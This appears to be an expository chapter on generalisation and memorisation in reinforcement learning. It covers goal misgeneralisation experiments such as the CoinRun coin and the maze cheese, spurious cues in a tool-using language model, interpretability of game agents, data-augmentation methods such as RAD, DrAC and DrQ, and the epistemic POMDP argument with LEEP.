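Langosco and colleagues plotted their failure rates but did not list the values. Their baseline was how often a policy would miss the coin if the coin were invisible and could only be touched by accident. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it a little less often than this, so seeing the coin may have had some effect on them.

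When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents ran past it to the end roughly a third as often as before, judging by the plot. This failure rate fell further as they moved the coin in more levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it.

The problem was harder to fix in a maze version. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

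*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* offers an explanation for why an agent may not learn the intended goal when only a few training levels distinguish it from a substitute. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels distinguishes the two goals. A policy that always pursues the substitute loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, it can stop at this one when α is no larger than ε.

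The same paper measured the threshold in three grid worlds. In two of the tasks, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, and in the third until about 1% were. The paper also tested choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the agent's own. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels come up more often in training. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every version of this method worked with only 1% distinguishing levels. But the method has to find or create high-regret levels before it can repeat them, and it needs a good estimate of the best achievable reward. In a task with keys and chests, a version with a poor estimate did worse than random selection.

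### A lost skill or a wrong goal

A low score on changed levels can mean that the agent has lost its skill or is using it for something else. Langosco and colleagues count it as a capability failure if the agent dies or gets stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation if it runs past the coin and reaches the end, because it is then still capable but pursuing the wrong goal. They argue that goal misgeneralisation can be more dangerous, since a capable agent can do more harm than an accident-prone one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain the idea.

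They also proposed a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. In one, the agent is heading for some goal and makes occasional random moves. In the other, it follows a fixed rule that maps what is directly in front of it to a move. They tried the test on four types of path through a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a lower number means that the explanation fits better:

| Path | Misfit as goal-seeking | Misfit as a fixed rule | Probability of goal-seeking |
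|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path leads to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path mostly wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misfit is the negative logarithm of the path's probability under that explanation. The second path counts as goal misgeneralisation because it is clearly goal-directed but earns no reward. The researchers built these paths by hand, so the result shows the definition works in clear cases. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

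A single left or right turn at the fork is little behaviour to judge an agent by. An agent that walks smoothly to the fork and turns the wrong way 40 times out of 40 has clearly kept its skill. One that turns correctly half the time could be guessing or following a cue that the test pictures did not control.

A test can show that an agent learned the wrong goal without showing which goal it learned. "Run right" and "go to the end wall" produce the same behaviour on every normal CoinRun level, so Langosco and colleagues tested between them by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going, which supports "run right".

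A substitute can also be a useful step towards the real goal. In the keys-and-chests task, agents earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys, and they trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the on-screen inventory.

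### Which cue an agent prefers

When two cues fit the training data equally well, which one the agent follows depends on what the network and training method make easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent preferred colour to shape, choosing the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

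Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a larger experiment, where shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They trained each agent only once. Both experiments used convolutional networks and PPO, so the preference seems to depend on details such as the particular shapes and colours.

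Agents also kept seeking in the second stage what they had learned to seek in the first. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises that sum to a fixed target. A feature that already has value therefore leaves less for the others to gain. As a simplified illustration, suppose the target is 8 and shape gains value three times as fast as colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 6 and "red" a value of 2. If the next goal is a black cross, it starts with a value of 6, and "black" gains only 0.5 of the remaining 2. Training on the black cross from the start would have given "black" a value of 2.

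In Atari games, an experimenter can create conflicts between the concept and the cue by altering the game. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a *Pong* agent that reached the maximum score by estimating the ball's height from the height of the opponent's paddle. If the opponent behaves differently, the agent misses the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on altered versions of many Atari games and found that they failed even when the changes made the game simpler, regardless of the training algorithm.

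### Cues that track progress

In the coin experiment, the misleading cue is the same in every level. Song and colleagues studied cues that are reliable within a level but differ between levels, as background scenery does in Sonic. They call the result observational overfitting. They kept the rules of the task fixed and changed only what the agent sees:

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the true state of the game, such as the positions and speeds of its objects. The function f encodes the state in the same way in every level, while g_θ encodes it in a way that depends on the level's seed θ. The function h puts the two encodings side by side. Because g_θ is computed from the state, its output changes with every move and tracks the agent's progress exactly. This output carries enough information to choose the right action in its own level, but the encoding is different in the next level.

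Testing on ordinary held-out levels reveals whether an agent relies on this kind of cue, and training on more levels reduces that reliance, because no single way of interpreting g_θ works in every level. Neither method works when the cue is the coin's position.

The linear system described earlier, in which training reward does not depend on how the policy blends the two encodings, is a special case of this design. By default, the general encoding had 100 values and the level-specific one had 1,000. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific values, so quadrupling them would about double it. Adding more linear layers to the policy reduced the gap. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so the improvement must come from how training reaches a solution.

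Results varied more in simulated control tasks with ten training levels. Agents improved on new levels in some tasks, such as balancing a pole, but not in others. Wider or deeper networks often helped, but this depended on the task and on the function each artificial neuron applies to its input.

For convolutional networks, Song and colleagues made each encoding one half of an image. The three networks ranked in the same order as on CoinRun. The researchers then removed the general half, so that the agent could succeed only by memorising each level's code. When the underlying system was linear, the network that generalised worst could memorise 30 levels but not 50. The next could memorise two but not five, and the largest, which generalised best, could not memorise even two. In the maze experiments, by contrast, larger convolutional networks memorised more and generalised better, so a network's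 size alone does not predict how much it will memorise.

The design makes the problem easier in one respect, because the misleading half of the image never moves and a penalty on the weights applied to it would remove the cue. In a real game, scenery and useful objects share the same parts of the screen.

### A cue test on a language model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, applied the method to a language model that could search the web or run Python code. Its training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems. In one experiment, every factual question carried a label that looked like a reference to a web index. The researchers then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the label:

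| Test problems | Searches without label | Searches with label | Correct without label | Correct with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.9% | 40.1% | 84.4% | 83.0% |

The label raised the search rate on school problems by 39 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a model trained without labels. The share of correct answers barely changed, because the model could search and then ignore the result, so a test that scored only answers would not have detected the cue's effect.

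Yang and colleagues also weakened the link between cue and search for a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer. When 80% of the training examples with the cue called for a search, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, the effect was zero. Removing the effect took far more exceptions than in the coin experiment, though each result comes from a single training run.

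The meaning of the label also mattered. Attaching labels that suggested programming to the same factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. A language model already associates words with particular uses before reinforcement learning starts, so it may pick up some coinciding cues much more easily than others.

### Looking inside the network

Cue-conflict tests require a list of suspects, and inspecting the network can help to supply one. Saliency maps drew attention to the Sonic scoreboard in this way. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, used a more detailed method on an agent trained on CoinRun. Besides choosing actions, its network estimates the chance of reaching the coin, called the value. The method divides this estimate among the units of a hidden layer:

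contribution of unit i = aᵢ · (average sensitivity of the value to unit i as all units rise from 0 to a)

Here a is the list of the units' activations on the current screen, and aᵢ is the activation of unit i. The contributions add up to the value on this screen minus the value with every unit at zero. Hilton and colleagues then combined the units into a few features and looked at the parts of the screen that activated each feature most. Some features responded to coins, which raised the value, and others to saws or enemies, which usually lowered it.

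To check this reading, they edited the network to remove the feature for saws. The share of levels in which a saw killed the agent rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other deaths hardly changed. But when the saws were made invisible, they killed the unedited agent in 32.20% of levels. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting saws, which the inspection had missed.

The features made much less sense when the training set was small. The researchers trained two networks at each of seven training-set sizes, and two of them judged whether each network's features responded consistently to the same objects and affected the value in a sensible way. Averaged over networks and judges, the results were:

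| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels. In one trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly during an episode and its features concentrated on background objects, which suggests that the network had memorised how long each level took. But the judgements were subjective. Individual ratings for networks trained on 100 levels ranged from 4% to 53%. The judges could also sometimes guess the size of the training set from the value graphs, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

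A feature that clearly detects coins does not show that the agent is pursuing coins. The researchers who ran the displaced-coin experiment also tested Hilton and colleagues' published network on levels with moved coins. The network ran past the coins to the end of the level, as the researchers' own agents had, although the test used a slightly different version of the game.

Inspection can't reliably divide credit between cues that always appear together. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a network whose value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of a level comes into view. The end always has both a coin and a long wall, so the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result.

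The value and the policy can also depend on different cues. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, the value was highest just before the end wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to it across 950 images. Yet under its policy, the agent went straight through the permeable wall. An explanation of the value is therefore only indirect evidence about what the agent will do.

A policy in the form of a decision tree can be read directly as a series of yes-or-no conditions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes one trained in a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Reading the tree showed that the policy solved only that layout, and tests with the goal and lava in other places confirmed this. The agent got stuck in those tests, which looks more like a lost skill than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

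## Data augmentation as a remedy and as a test

An experimenter with only a few levels or pictures can still vary how they look. Shifting a game screen by a few pixels, recolouring it or covering part of it often leaves the right action unchanged, so the agent can train on many versions of each sample. This technique, called data augmentation, makes recognising exact images less useful because the agent rarely sees the same one twice. An experimenter can also alter the images only at test time, to find out whether the agent's success depends on the features that were changed.

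### The condition a change must meet

An alteration is safe if the best action and the value are the same before and after it. The value is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, write the condition in terms of Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s:

Q(f(s, ν), a) = Q(s, a) for every s, a and ν

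Here f is the alteration and ν is its random setting, such as the distance and direction of a shift. If every action keeps its Q-value, the best action stays the best. For agents that learn a policy π and a value V separately, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, require both to stay the same:

π(a | f(s, ν)) = π(a | s) and V(f(s, ν)) = V(s)

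Shifting a picture by up to four pixels in each direction gives 9 × 9 = 81 versions, so the 20 pictures at the fork become 1,620 images. But these images still show only 20 objects, each with one answer. A network that stores each object's outline instead of its exact pixels can still memorise all 20 answers.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two assumptions behind data augmentation. One is that altering the image preserves the best action, which helps an agent learn from less experience. The other is that the added variety reflects the designer's prior knowledge of how new environments will differ, which narrows the generalisation gap. The survey also separates augmentation from domain randomisation, in which the experimenter changes settings inside the simulator. Augmentation alters only the finished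 image, so it can change a wall's colour but not its position.

### Masks, crops and shifts

Cobbe and colleagues covered parts of each CoinRun screen with rectangles of various sizes and random colours. This helped agents trained on 500 levels complete more levels they had not seen in training. Combining the rectangles with batch normalisation and a penalty on large weights, which also reduce overfitting, worked only slightly better than the best single method. This suggests that all three address much the same problem.

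*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compares many image alterations using a method called RAD. RAD alters the images just before the network trains on them and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. If the agent sees several consecutive frames at once, RAD alters them all in the same way, since a different shift in each frame would look like motion.

They trained PPO agents on 100 or 200 levels of three Procgen games. BigFish is a game of eating smaller fish, StarPilot is a shooting game, and Jumper requires the agent to find its way to a goal. The average scores on new levels over three runs included:

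| Game and training levels | No change | Crop | Coloured masks | Colour jitter | Random convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish, 100 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| BigFish, 200 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| StarPilot, 100 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| StarPilot, 200 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 20.6 | 11.0 |
| Jumper, 100 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Jumper, 200 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

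Cropping helped more than doubling the training set in BigFish, where agents trained on 100 cropped levels outscored agents trained on 200 unaltered ones. With 200 levels, though, it was the only one of eight alterations that raised the BigFish score. The other seven lowered it, and random convolution, which recolours the whole screen, cut it by almost three quarters. In Jumper, colour jitter seemed to help with 100 levels but not with 200. With three runs and eight alterations, one alteration may look useful by luck.

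Kostrikov and colleagues used small shifts in a method called DrQ, which trains a network to estimate Q-values. Normally the target for each estimate is the reward r just received plus the discounted Q-value of the next state s′. DrQ averages that second part over K shifted versions of the next image:

target y = r + γ · (1/K) · Σₖ Q(f(s′, ν′ₖ), a′ₖ)

Here γ is the discount and a′ₖ is the action the policy picks for version k. DrQ then trains the estimates for M shifted versions of the current image towards the same target:

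loss = (1/M) · Σₘ (Q(f(s, νₘ), a) − y)²

Averaging makes the target less noisy, and the shared target pushes all versions of an image towards the same Q-value. The main experiments used K = M = 2.

Kostrikov and colleagues found that, without shifts, larger image networks did worse than smaller ones on simulated control tasks, a sign that they were overfitting to limited experience. With shifts, networks of all sizes performed about equally well. On 26 Atari games with only 100,000 steps of training, the median score rose from 5.8% to 26.8% of the human level. These agents faced the same tasks in training and testing, so the results show faster learning from little experience but don't directly measure performance on new levels.

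### How altered images can distort an update

RAD feeds altered images straight into the PPO update, and Raileanu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. PPO makes several updates from one batch of experience, so the policy drifts away from the one that collected the data. To correct for the drift, PPO weights each action by a ratio:

ratio = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The training objective multiplies the ratio π(a | s) / π_old(a | s) by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's average action in that state. Before the first update, the current policy π and the old policy π_old are identical, so the ratio is 1. If the program uses the altered image f(s) only in the numerator, the ratio becomes π(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s), which can be far from 1 before any learning has happened.

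Suppose the agent chose "left" with probability 0.2 and the move paid off, but the network gives "left" a probability of 0.8 when the screen is recoloured. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a ratio of 4. PPO provides no incentive to make a good move more likely once this ratio passes a limit, 1.2 in these experiments, so the agent learns nothing from the move. If the two probabilities are swapped, the ratio is 0.25 and the move gets a quarter of its proper weight. Computing both probabilities from the recoloured image restores the starting ratio of 1, but Raileanu and colleagues reject that too, because the agent chose its action after seeing the original image.

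Their own method, DrAC, computes the PPO objective on original images and subtracts two penalties:

objective = J_PPO − α · [ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|f(s))) + (V(s) − V(f(s)))² ]

KL measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities and is zero when they match. The second penalty likewise measures the difference between the two values. Both penalties treat the network's output for the original image as fixed, so training on them adjusts only its output for the altered image. The weight α was 0.1.

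Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, with ten runs per method. They divided each score by that of ordinary PPO on the same game and averaged over the 16 games:

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no augmentation | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RAD, best alteration for each game | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| DrAC, best alteration for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
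| Same, penalty on the policy only | 117.7 | 126.6 |
| Same, penalty on the value only | 108.2 | 115.4 |
| DrAC, crop in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| DrAC, alteration picked at random each time | 99.5 | 103.4 |
| DrAC, automatic choice | 118.9 | 139.7 |

The researchers picked the best alteration for each game by its score in the test environments, which makes those rows somewhat too favourable. The automatic version avoids this problem by choosing during training. Before each update it picks the alteration with the highest value of

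recent average reward after using f + c · √(log t / N(f))

where t counts the updates so far, N(f) counts how often the program has used f, and c was 0.1. The second term gives rarely used alterations another chance. The choice depends on reward in the training levels, though, and an alteration that speeds up training need not be the one that helps most on new levels.

A few games account for much of the average gain. When the augmentation was chosen automatically, the score on new levels rose from 4.0 to 9.7 in BigFish and from 5.0 to 8.9 in Plunder. The median over all games was 118.5, below the mean of 139.7.

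Raileanu and colleagues also compared RAD and DrAC in three games, using greyscale and random convolution. RAD did much worse than PPO without augmentation, while DrAC did as well as PPO or better. Some of the drops in performance in the RAD table may therefore come from the distorted update and not from the alterations.

### Random network layers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, put a small convolutional layer with random weights in front of the agent's network and drew new weights at every training iteration. The layer changes colours and textures but largely keeps the outlines and positions of objects. One time in ten, the agent gets the original image. A penalty also pushes the network to represent both versions alike:

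penalty = β · ‖h(f(s; φ)) − h(s)‖²

Here φ stands for the random weights and h for the activity of the network's last hidden layer. At test time, the agent averages its action probabilities over ten random versions of each image.

Before turning to agents, they tried the random layer on a classifier of dog and cat photographs. All the dogs in the training set were bright and all the cats dark, and the test set reversed this. An ordinary network got 95% right in training and 40.3% on the test, which is worse than guessing. Converting the photographs to greyscale raised the test score to 70.9%, and the random layer raised it to 84.4%. Colour jitter, which varied brightness, contrast and saturation within limits, reached only 43.5%, possibly because a cue that varies only a little remains almost as useful as before.

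In CoinRun, Lee and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels using half of the game's visual themes, then tested them on 1,000 new levels with the other half. Agents with the random layer completed 58.7% of the new levels, compared with 39.8% for agents trained with coloured masks.

Raileanu and colleagues found that the same method averaged only 78% of ordinary PPO's score on new levels in the standard Procgen test. It did beat PPO in CoinRun (9.3 against 8.5), the game on which Lee and colleagues had tuned its settings. In the standard test, new levels draw their themes from the same pool as the training levels, so an agent gains less from ignoring colour and texture but still has to learn from distorted images.

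### Changes that alter the right action

Mirroring an image is harmless for a program that labels photographs, since a mirrored cat is still a cat. In a game it usually swaps the correct actions. If an enemy approaches from the left and the agent should run right, the mirrored screen calls for running left. In a symmetrical game the training program can repair this by swapping the actions as well:

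Q(mirror(s), swap(a)) = Q(s, a)

Swapping the left and right actions in mirrored views fails at the fork. The steering actions on the way there do need swapping, because an agent that has to steer left towards the fork should steer right in the mirrored view. But a mirrored picture of a chair still means "go left", so swapping the final turn would teach the agent to go right for chairs. Mirroring only the picture, and not the corridor around it, avoids the problem.

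*rQdia* (2025) makes the same point about rotating the screen when the agent earns reward for moving right. Whether rotation is safe depends on the controls. Rotation was the best alteration in CaveFlyer, where the player turns a ship and moves it along its own heading, so moving forward works the same way at any angle. Mirroring was the best alteration in BossFight but brought no gain, since DrAC scored 7.5 with it on new levels and PPO scored 7.7 without it.

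Recolouring removes information when the task depends on colour. Lee and colleagues say their method would fail if good and bad objects had the same shape and differed only in colour. They then trained an agent to collect gold coins and avoid silver ones, and it succeeded despite the random layer. They attribute this to cues such as the coins' locations, which stayed the same because the map never changed. An agent that relied on location instead of colour would fail once the coins moved. Matching a coloured key to a door is safer, because the random layer changes both colours in the same way and they still match.

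Masks and crops can break the condition by hiding something the agent needs, such as an enemy at the edge of the screen. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that badly chosen augmentations can interfere with learning important features, and that strong augmentations can make Q-value estimates erratic.

Changing the colours does not add new layouts. Laskin and colleagues give this as the reason augmentation helped little in Jumper, where the agent must handle unfamiliar maps. In Procgen's Maze, cropping with DrAC raised the score on new mazes from 5.7 to 6.6 but lowered it on training mazes from 9.1 to 8.3. This halved the gap between the two scores, but nearly half of the reduction came from the lower training score.

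The random layer did better on new mazes, scoring 8.0. One possible reason is that a network can recognise a training maze by its wall texture, and recolouring removes that cue. The result should be treated with caution because another method in the same comparison scored 8.2 on its training mazes and 10.0 on new ones, which is hard to explain.

Robot policies show a similar limit. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) trained policies on recorded movements. Those trained with one kind of visual variation performed reasonably well under another kind but had limited success when the table height changed.

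### Which alterations help, and where to apply them

Recent work mostly finds that an alteration helps against changes that resemble it. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random convolution works better when the test changes colours, and blending in other images works better when the test puts a video in the background. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses both, choosing one at random for each training batch. *DeGuV* (2025) notes that a wider variety of alterations slows training because it gives the agent more to learn. The small shifts in DrQ sped training up, perhaps because they change so little.

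In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) tested augmentation on two large robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which had already learned from images, text and demonstrations. They trained the models further with PPO on ten tabletop tasks, then tested them on 1,662 altered versions of such tasks, with changes to textures, lighting, object layout, camera position or image noise.

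PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value. The critic serves only to train the actor. Grooten and Vanschoren altered the images for one or both, either by blending in a random photograph at half strength or by shifting the image up to ten pixels. The average success rates on altered tasks were:

| Alteration during training | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
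| None | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Blending, critic only | 81.7% | 66.0% |
| Shifting, critic only | 78.9% | 76.0% |
| Blending and shifting, critic only | 75.9% | 69.0% |
| Blending, actor and critic | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Blending helped π0.5 most with image noise, its weakest area, where its success rate rose from 40.7% to 67.8%. Shifting helped GR00T most with camera position, its weakest area. Grooten and Vanschoren therefore recommend choosing the alteration that most resembles whatever the model handles worst. Combining the two alterations worked less well than using the better one alone. Blend strength mattered less, and π0.5 still succeeded 76.6% of the time with images that were 90% unrelated photograph.

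Altering the actor's images ruined training. Grooten and Vanschoren think the altered images led PPO to discard too many updates, the problem Raileanu and colleagues had described with the ratio. But they fed the altered images directly into the update, so the failure is not evidence against DrAC's separate penalties. In Procgen, the penalty on the policy had helped more than the penalty on the value.

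Altering only the critic's images helps even though the actor never sees them and the image-processing part of the model was frozen. The actor learns from the critic's value estimates, so a critic that is harder to mislead can train a better actor. The researchers trained each configuration only once. Scoring the same model twice changed the average by 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.77 for GR00T, but this doesn't measure how much a second training run would have differed.

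### Altering the images only at test time

To use an alteration as a test, the experimenter freezes the agent and scores it on the same levels with and without the change:

fall = average score on the original levels − average score on the altered levels

Testing an agent with data augmentation requires no new levels, so it works even for a game with a fixed set of levels. Unlike sticky actions and random starts, augmentation changes what the agent sees without changing its situation.

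Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on agents trained on a single CoinRun level, keeping the map but replacing the background. The success rate of ordinary PPO agents fell from 100% to 34.6%. Agents trained with coloured masks had a success rate of 41.9% after the same change, and agents trained with the random layer had a success rate of 78.1%.

The agents with the random layer depended much less on the background, but they had still seen only one map, and the result is no evidence that they could finish another. Passing the test shows only that an agent is insensitive to the particular change being tested. A replayed action sequence like the Brute's would pass perfectly, provided the obstacles always moved in the same way.

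An agent that is insensitive to one change may still be sensitive to another. Before any augmentation, PPO-trained π0.5 succeeded on 93.2% of its usual tasks, 95.9% of tasks with altered lighting and 40.7% of tasks with image noise, so a test that changed only the lighting would have made it seem robust.

If the score falls, the agent relied on something the alteration affected, but it could have been recognising individual levels or following a cue they all shared. The altered images may also be harder for any player. For their larger experiments, Lee and colleagues checked this by training other agents directly on the unseen themes, which gives an upper limit for comparison. The test should also use an alteration the agent did not train with, since an agent trained on crops will probably pass a cropping test whatever else it has memorised.

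Scores can miss smaller effects of a background change, because an agent may become less sure of its action and still choose correctly. Raileanu and colleagues therefore compared action probabilities before and after such a change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for DrAC with automatic choice of augmentation. Augmentation reduced the policies' dependence on the background but did not eliminate it.

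### Altering the 20 pictures

The agent at the fork turns correctly for all 20 training pictures. The experimenter could shift each picture slightly, repaint its room in a random colour, or cover the object with a plain rectangle large enough to hide its outline. Covering the object deliberately breaks the condition for augmentation, because nobody could tell from the picture which way to go. An agent that uses the concept should therefore drop to guessing:

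| Policy | Shifted | Room repainted | Object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of exact pixels | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Lookup table of object outlines | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| Background colour | 100% | about 50% | 100% |
| Concept | 100% | 100% | about 50% |

If the agent still gets all 20 right with the objects covered, it cannot be using the objects. It may be using the colour of the room, or it may have memorised other details of each background, such as a lamp or a crack in the wall. Repainting the rooms helps separate these explanations because it changes the colour but leaves the other details in place.

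The policy that uses a lookup table of outlines and the policy that uses the concept give the same results in every column. The experimenter could add more alterations, but if they all leave the outlines unchanged, the outlines would still identify each of the 20 objects. To tell the two policies apart, the experimenter has to test the agent on chairs it has never seen.

Repainting the rooms throughout training would have a similar limit. An agent using the colour rule would then get only about half the reward, so training would push it away from that rule. But an agent using a lookup table of outlines would still get full reward, so the agent could stop relying on colour and still memorise all 20 objects.

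## Reducing memorisation when no more levels can be had

Training on more levels is the surest way to reduce memorisation, but often no more are available. Apart from augmenting the data, an experimenter can then change the network, the learning algorithm, the share of training each level gets, or how the agent acts on a new level. These changes give the agent no evidence about levels it has not seen, so the gap between its performance on training levels and on new ones is hard to close.

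### Why the best policy for the training levels can fail on new ones

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in any zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works in 95% of zoos, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. With few training zoos, the robot can learn to read all of their maps correctly. Map reading then succeeds every time in training, so training favours it over looking through windows.

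Suppose the robot reads only 70% of new maps correctly. Suppose also that it is confident about 60% of new maps and right about 98% of those:

| Strategy | Training zoos | New zoos |
|---|---|---|
| Always read the map | 100% | 70% |
| Always look through the windows | 95% | 95% |
| Read the map if confident, otherwise look | 100% | 97% |

The last strategy works best of the three in new zoos, but training does not favour it, because always reading the map earns just as much reward during training.

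Ghosh and colleagues generalise the example. The training levels are consistent with many possible environments, which agree on those levels and differ elsewhere. For the zookeeper, each possible environment is a different way of matching maps to enclosures. The robot has to act in one of them without knowing which. If we give each environment a starting probability and update it on the evidence from training, the expected score of a policy π on new levels is

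expected score = Σ P(M | training levels) · J_M(π)

where the sum runs over the possible environments M, and J_M(π) is the policy's expected score in M. Ghosh and colleagues call the task of maximising this sum an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters. Here the map is in plain view, but the agent's limited training leaves its meaning uncertain. The formula is exact only if the starting probabilities are right, and nobody knows them for a real game, so its main use is to show what kind of policy to look for.

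Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy in a single environment made up of the training levels. A fixed rule with no memory or randomness can be optimal if that environment is fully visible, but it can do badly when the environment is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues showed this with a guessing game in which the agent names the item of clothing in a picture. It loses a point for each wrong guess and gets up to 20 tries per picture. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until it ran out of tries. An agent that worked through the labels from most to least likely did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

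Suppose a new picture has an 80% chance of being a shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat. An agent that always guesses "shirt" loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, while one that guesses "shirt" first and tries "coat" after a mistake loses 0.2. If the agent has no memory, its best policy is to choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being right. It then guesses "shirt" two-thirds of the time and loses about 0.8 points on average.

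The agent at the fork turns only once and can't correct a mistake, so its best choice is the turn more likely to be right. The argument matters more in mazes and other long tasks, where an agent can notice a mistake and recover.

When an agent is uncertain which environment it is in, the best action can even be one that isn't best in any single environment. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 point in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, and another action does the reverse. Both lose half a point on average, so the agent should do nothing, which scores 0.

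### The hidden maze

Many methods try to stop an agent from recognising levels by making it ignore whatever distinguishes them. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, tested an extreme version of this in Procgen's Maze. They hid the walls and the goal and kept the colours fixed, so the agent saw only a green spot marking its own position. They trained a recurrent policy, which keeps a memory of the episode so far, on 128 mazes. It succeeded in 85% of its training mazes, but on new mazes it never improved on the random policy it started with.

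An agent can identify a hidden maze by moving around in it. If it tries to go right and stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. Each attempt has two possible outcomes, so seven well-chosen attempts could in principle distinguish 2⁷ = 128 mazes. The agent can then follow the route it has memorised for that maze.

Hiding the details that distinguish levels is not enough when the solution depends on those details. An agent needs the positions of the walls to solve a maze, but those positions also distinguish one maze from another. In BigFish, by contrast, an agent can ignore the background and still choose the right fish to eat.

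The experiment is a harsh test of the idea, because hiding the walls also removed information that a skilled maze solver would use. Even so, an agent with memory could have felt its way along the right-hand wall, a general strategy that works in many unseen mazes, but training produced memorised routes instead.

### Exploring when the answer is uncertain

Ghosh and colleagues based a method called LEEP on their argument. It trains four policies, each on a different random selection of the training levels. Where the four disagree on a new level, the right action is probably uncertain. LEEP gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If one policy chooses left with probability 0.9 and another chooses right with probability 0.9, the agent goes each way about half the time. A penalty during training keeps each policy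 close to the combined one.

With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

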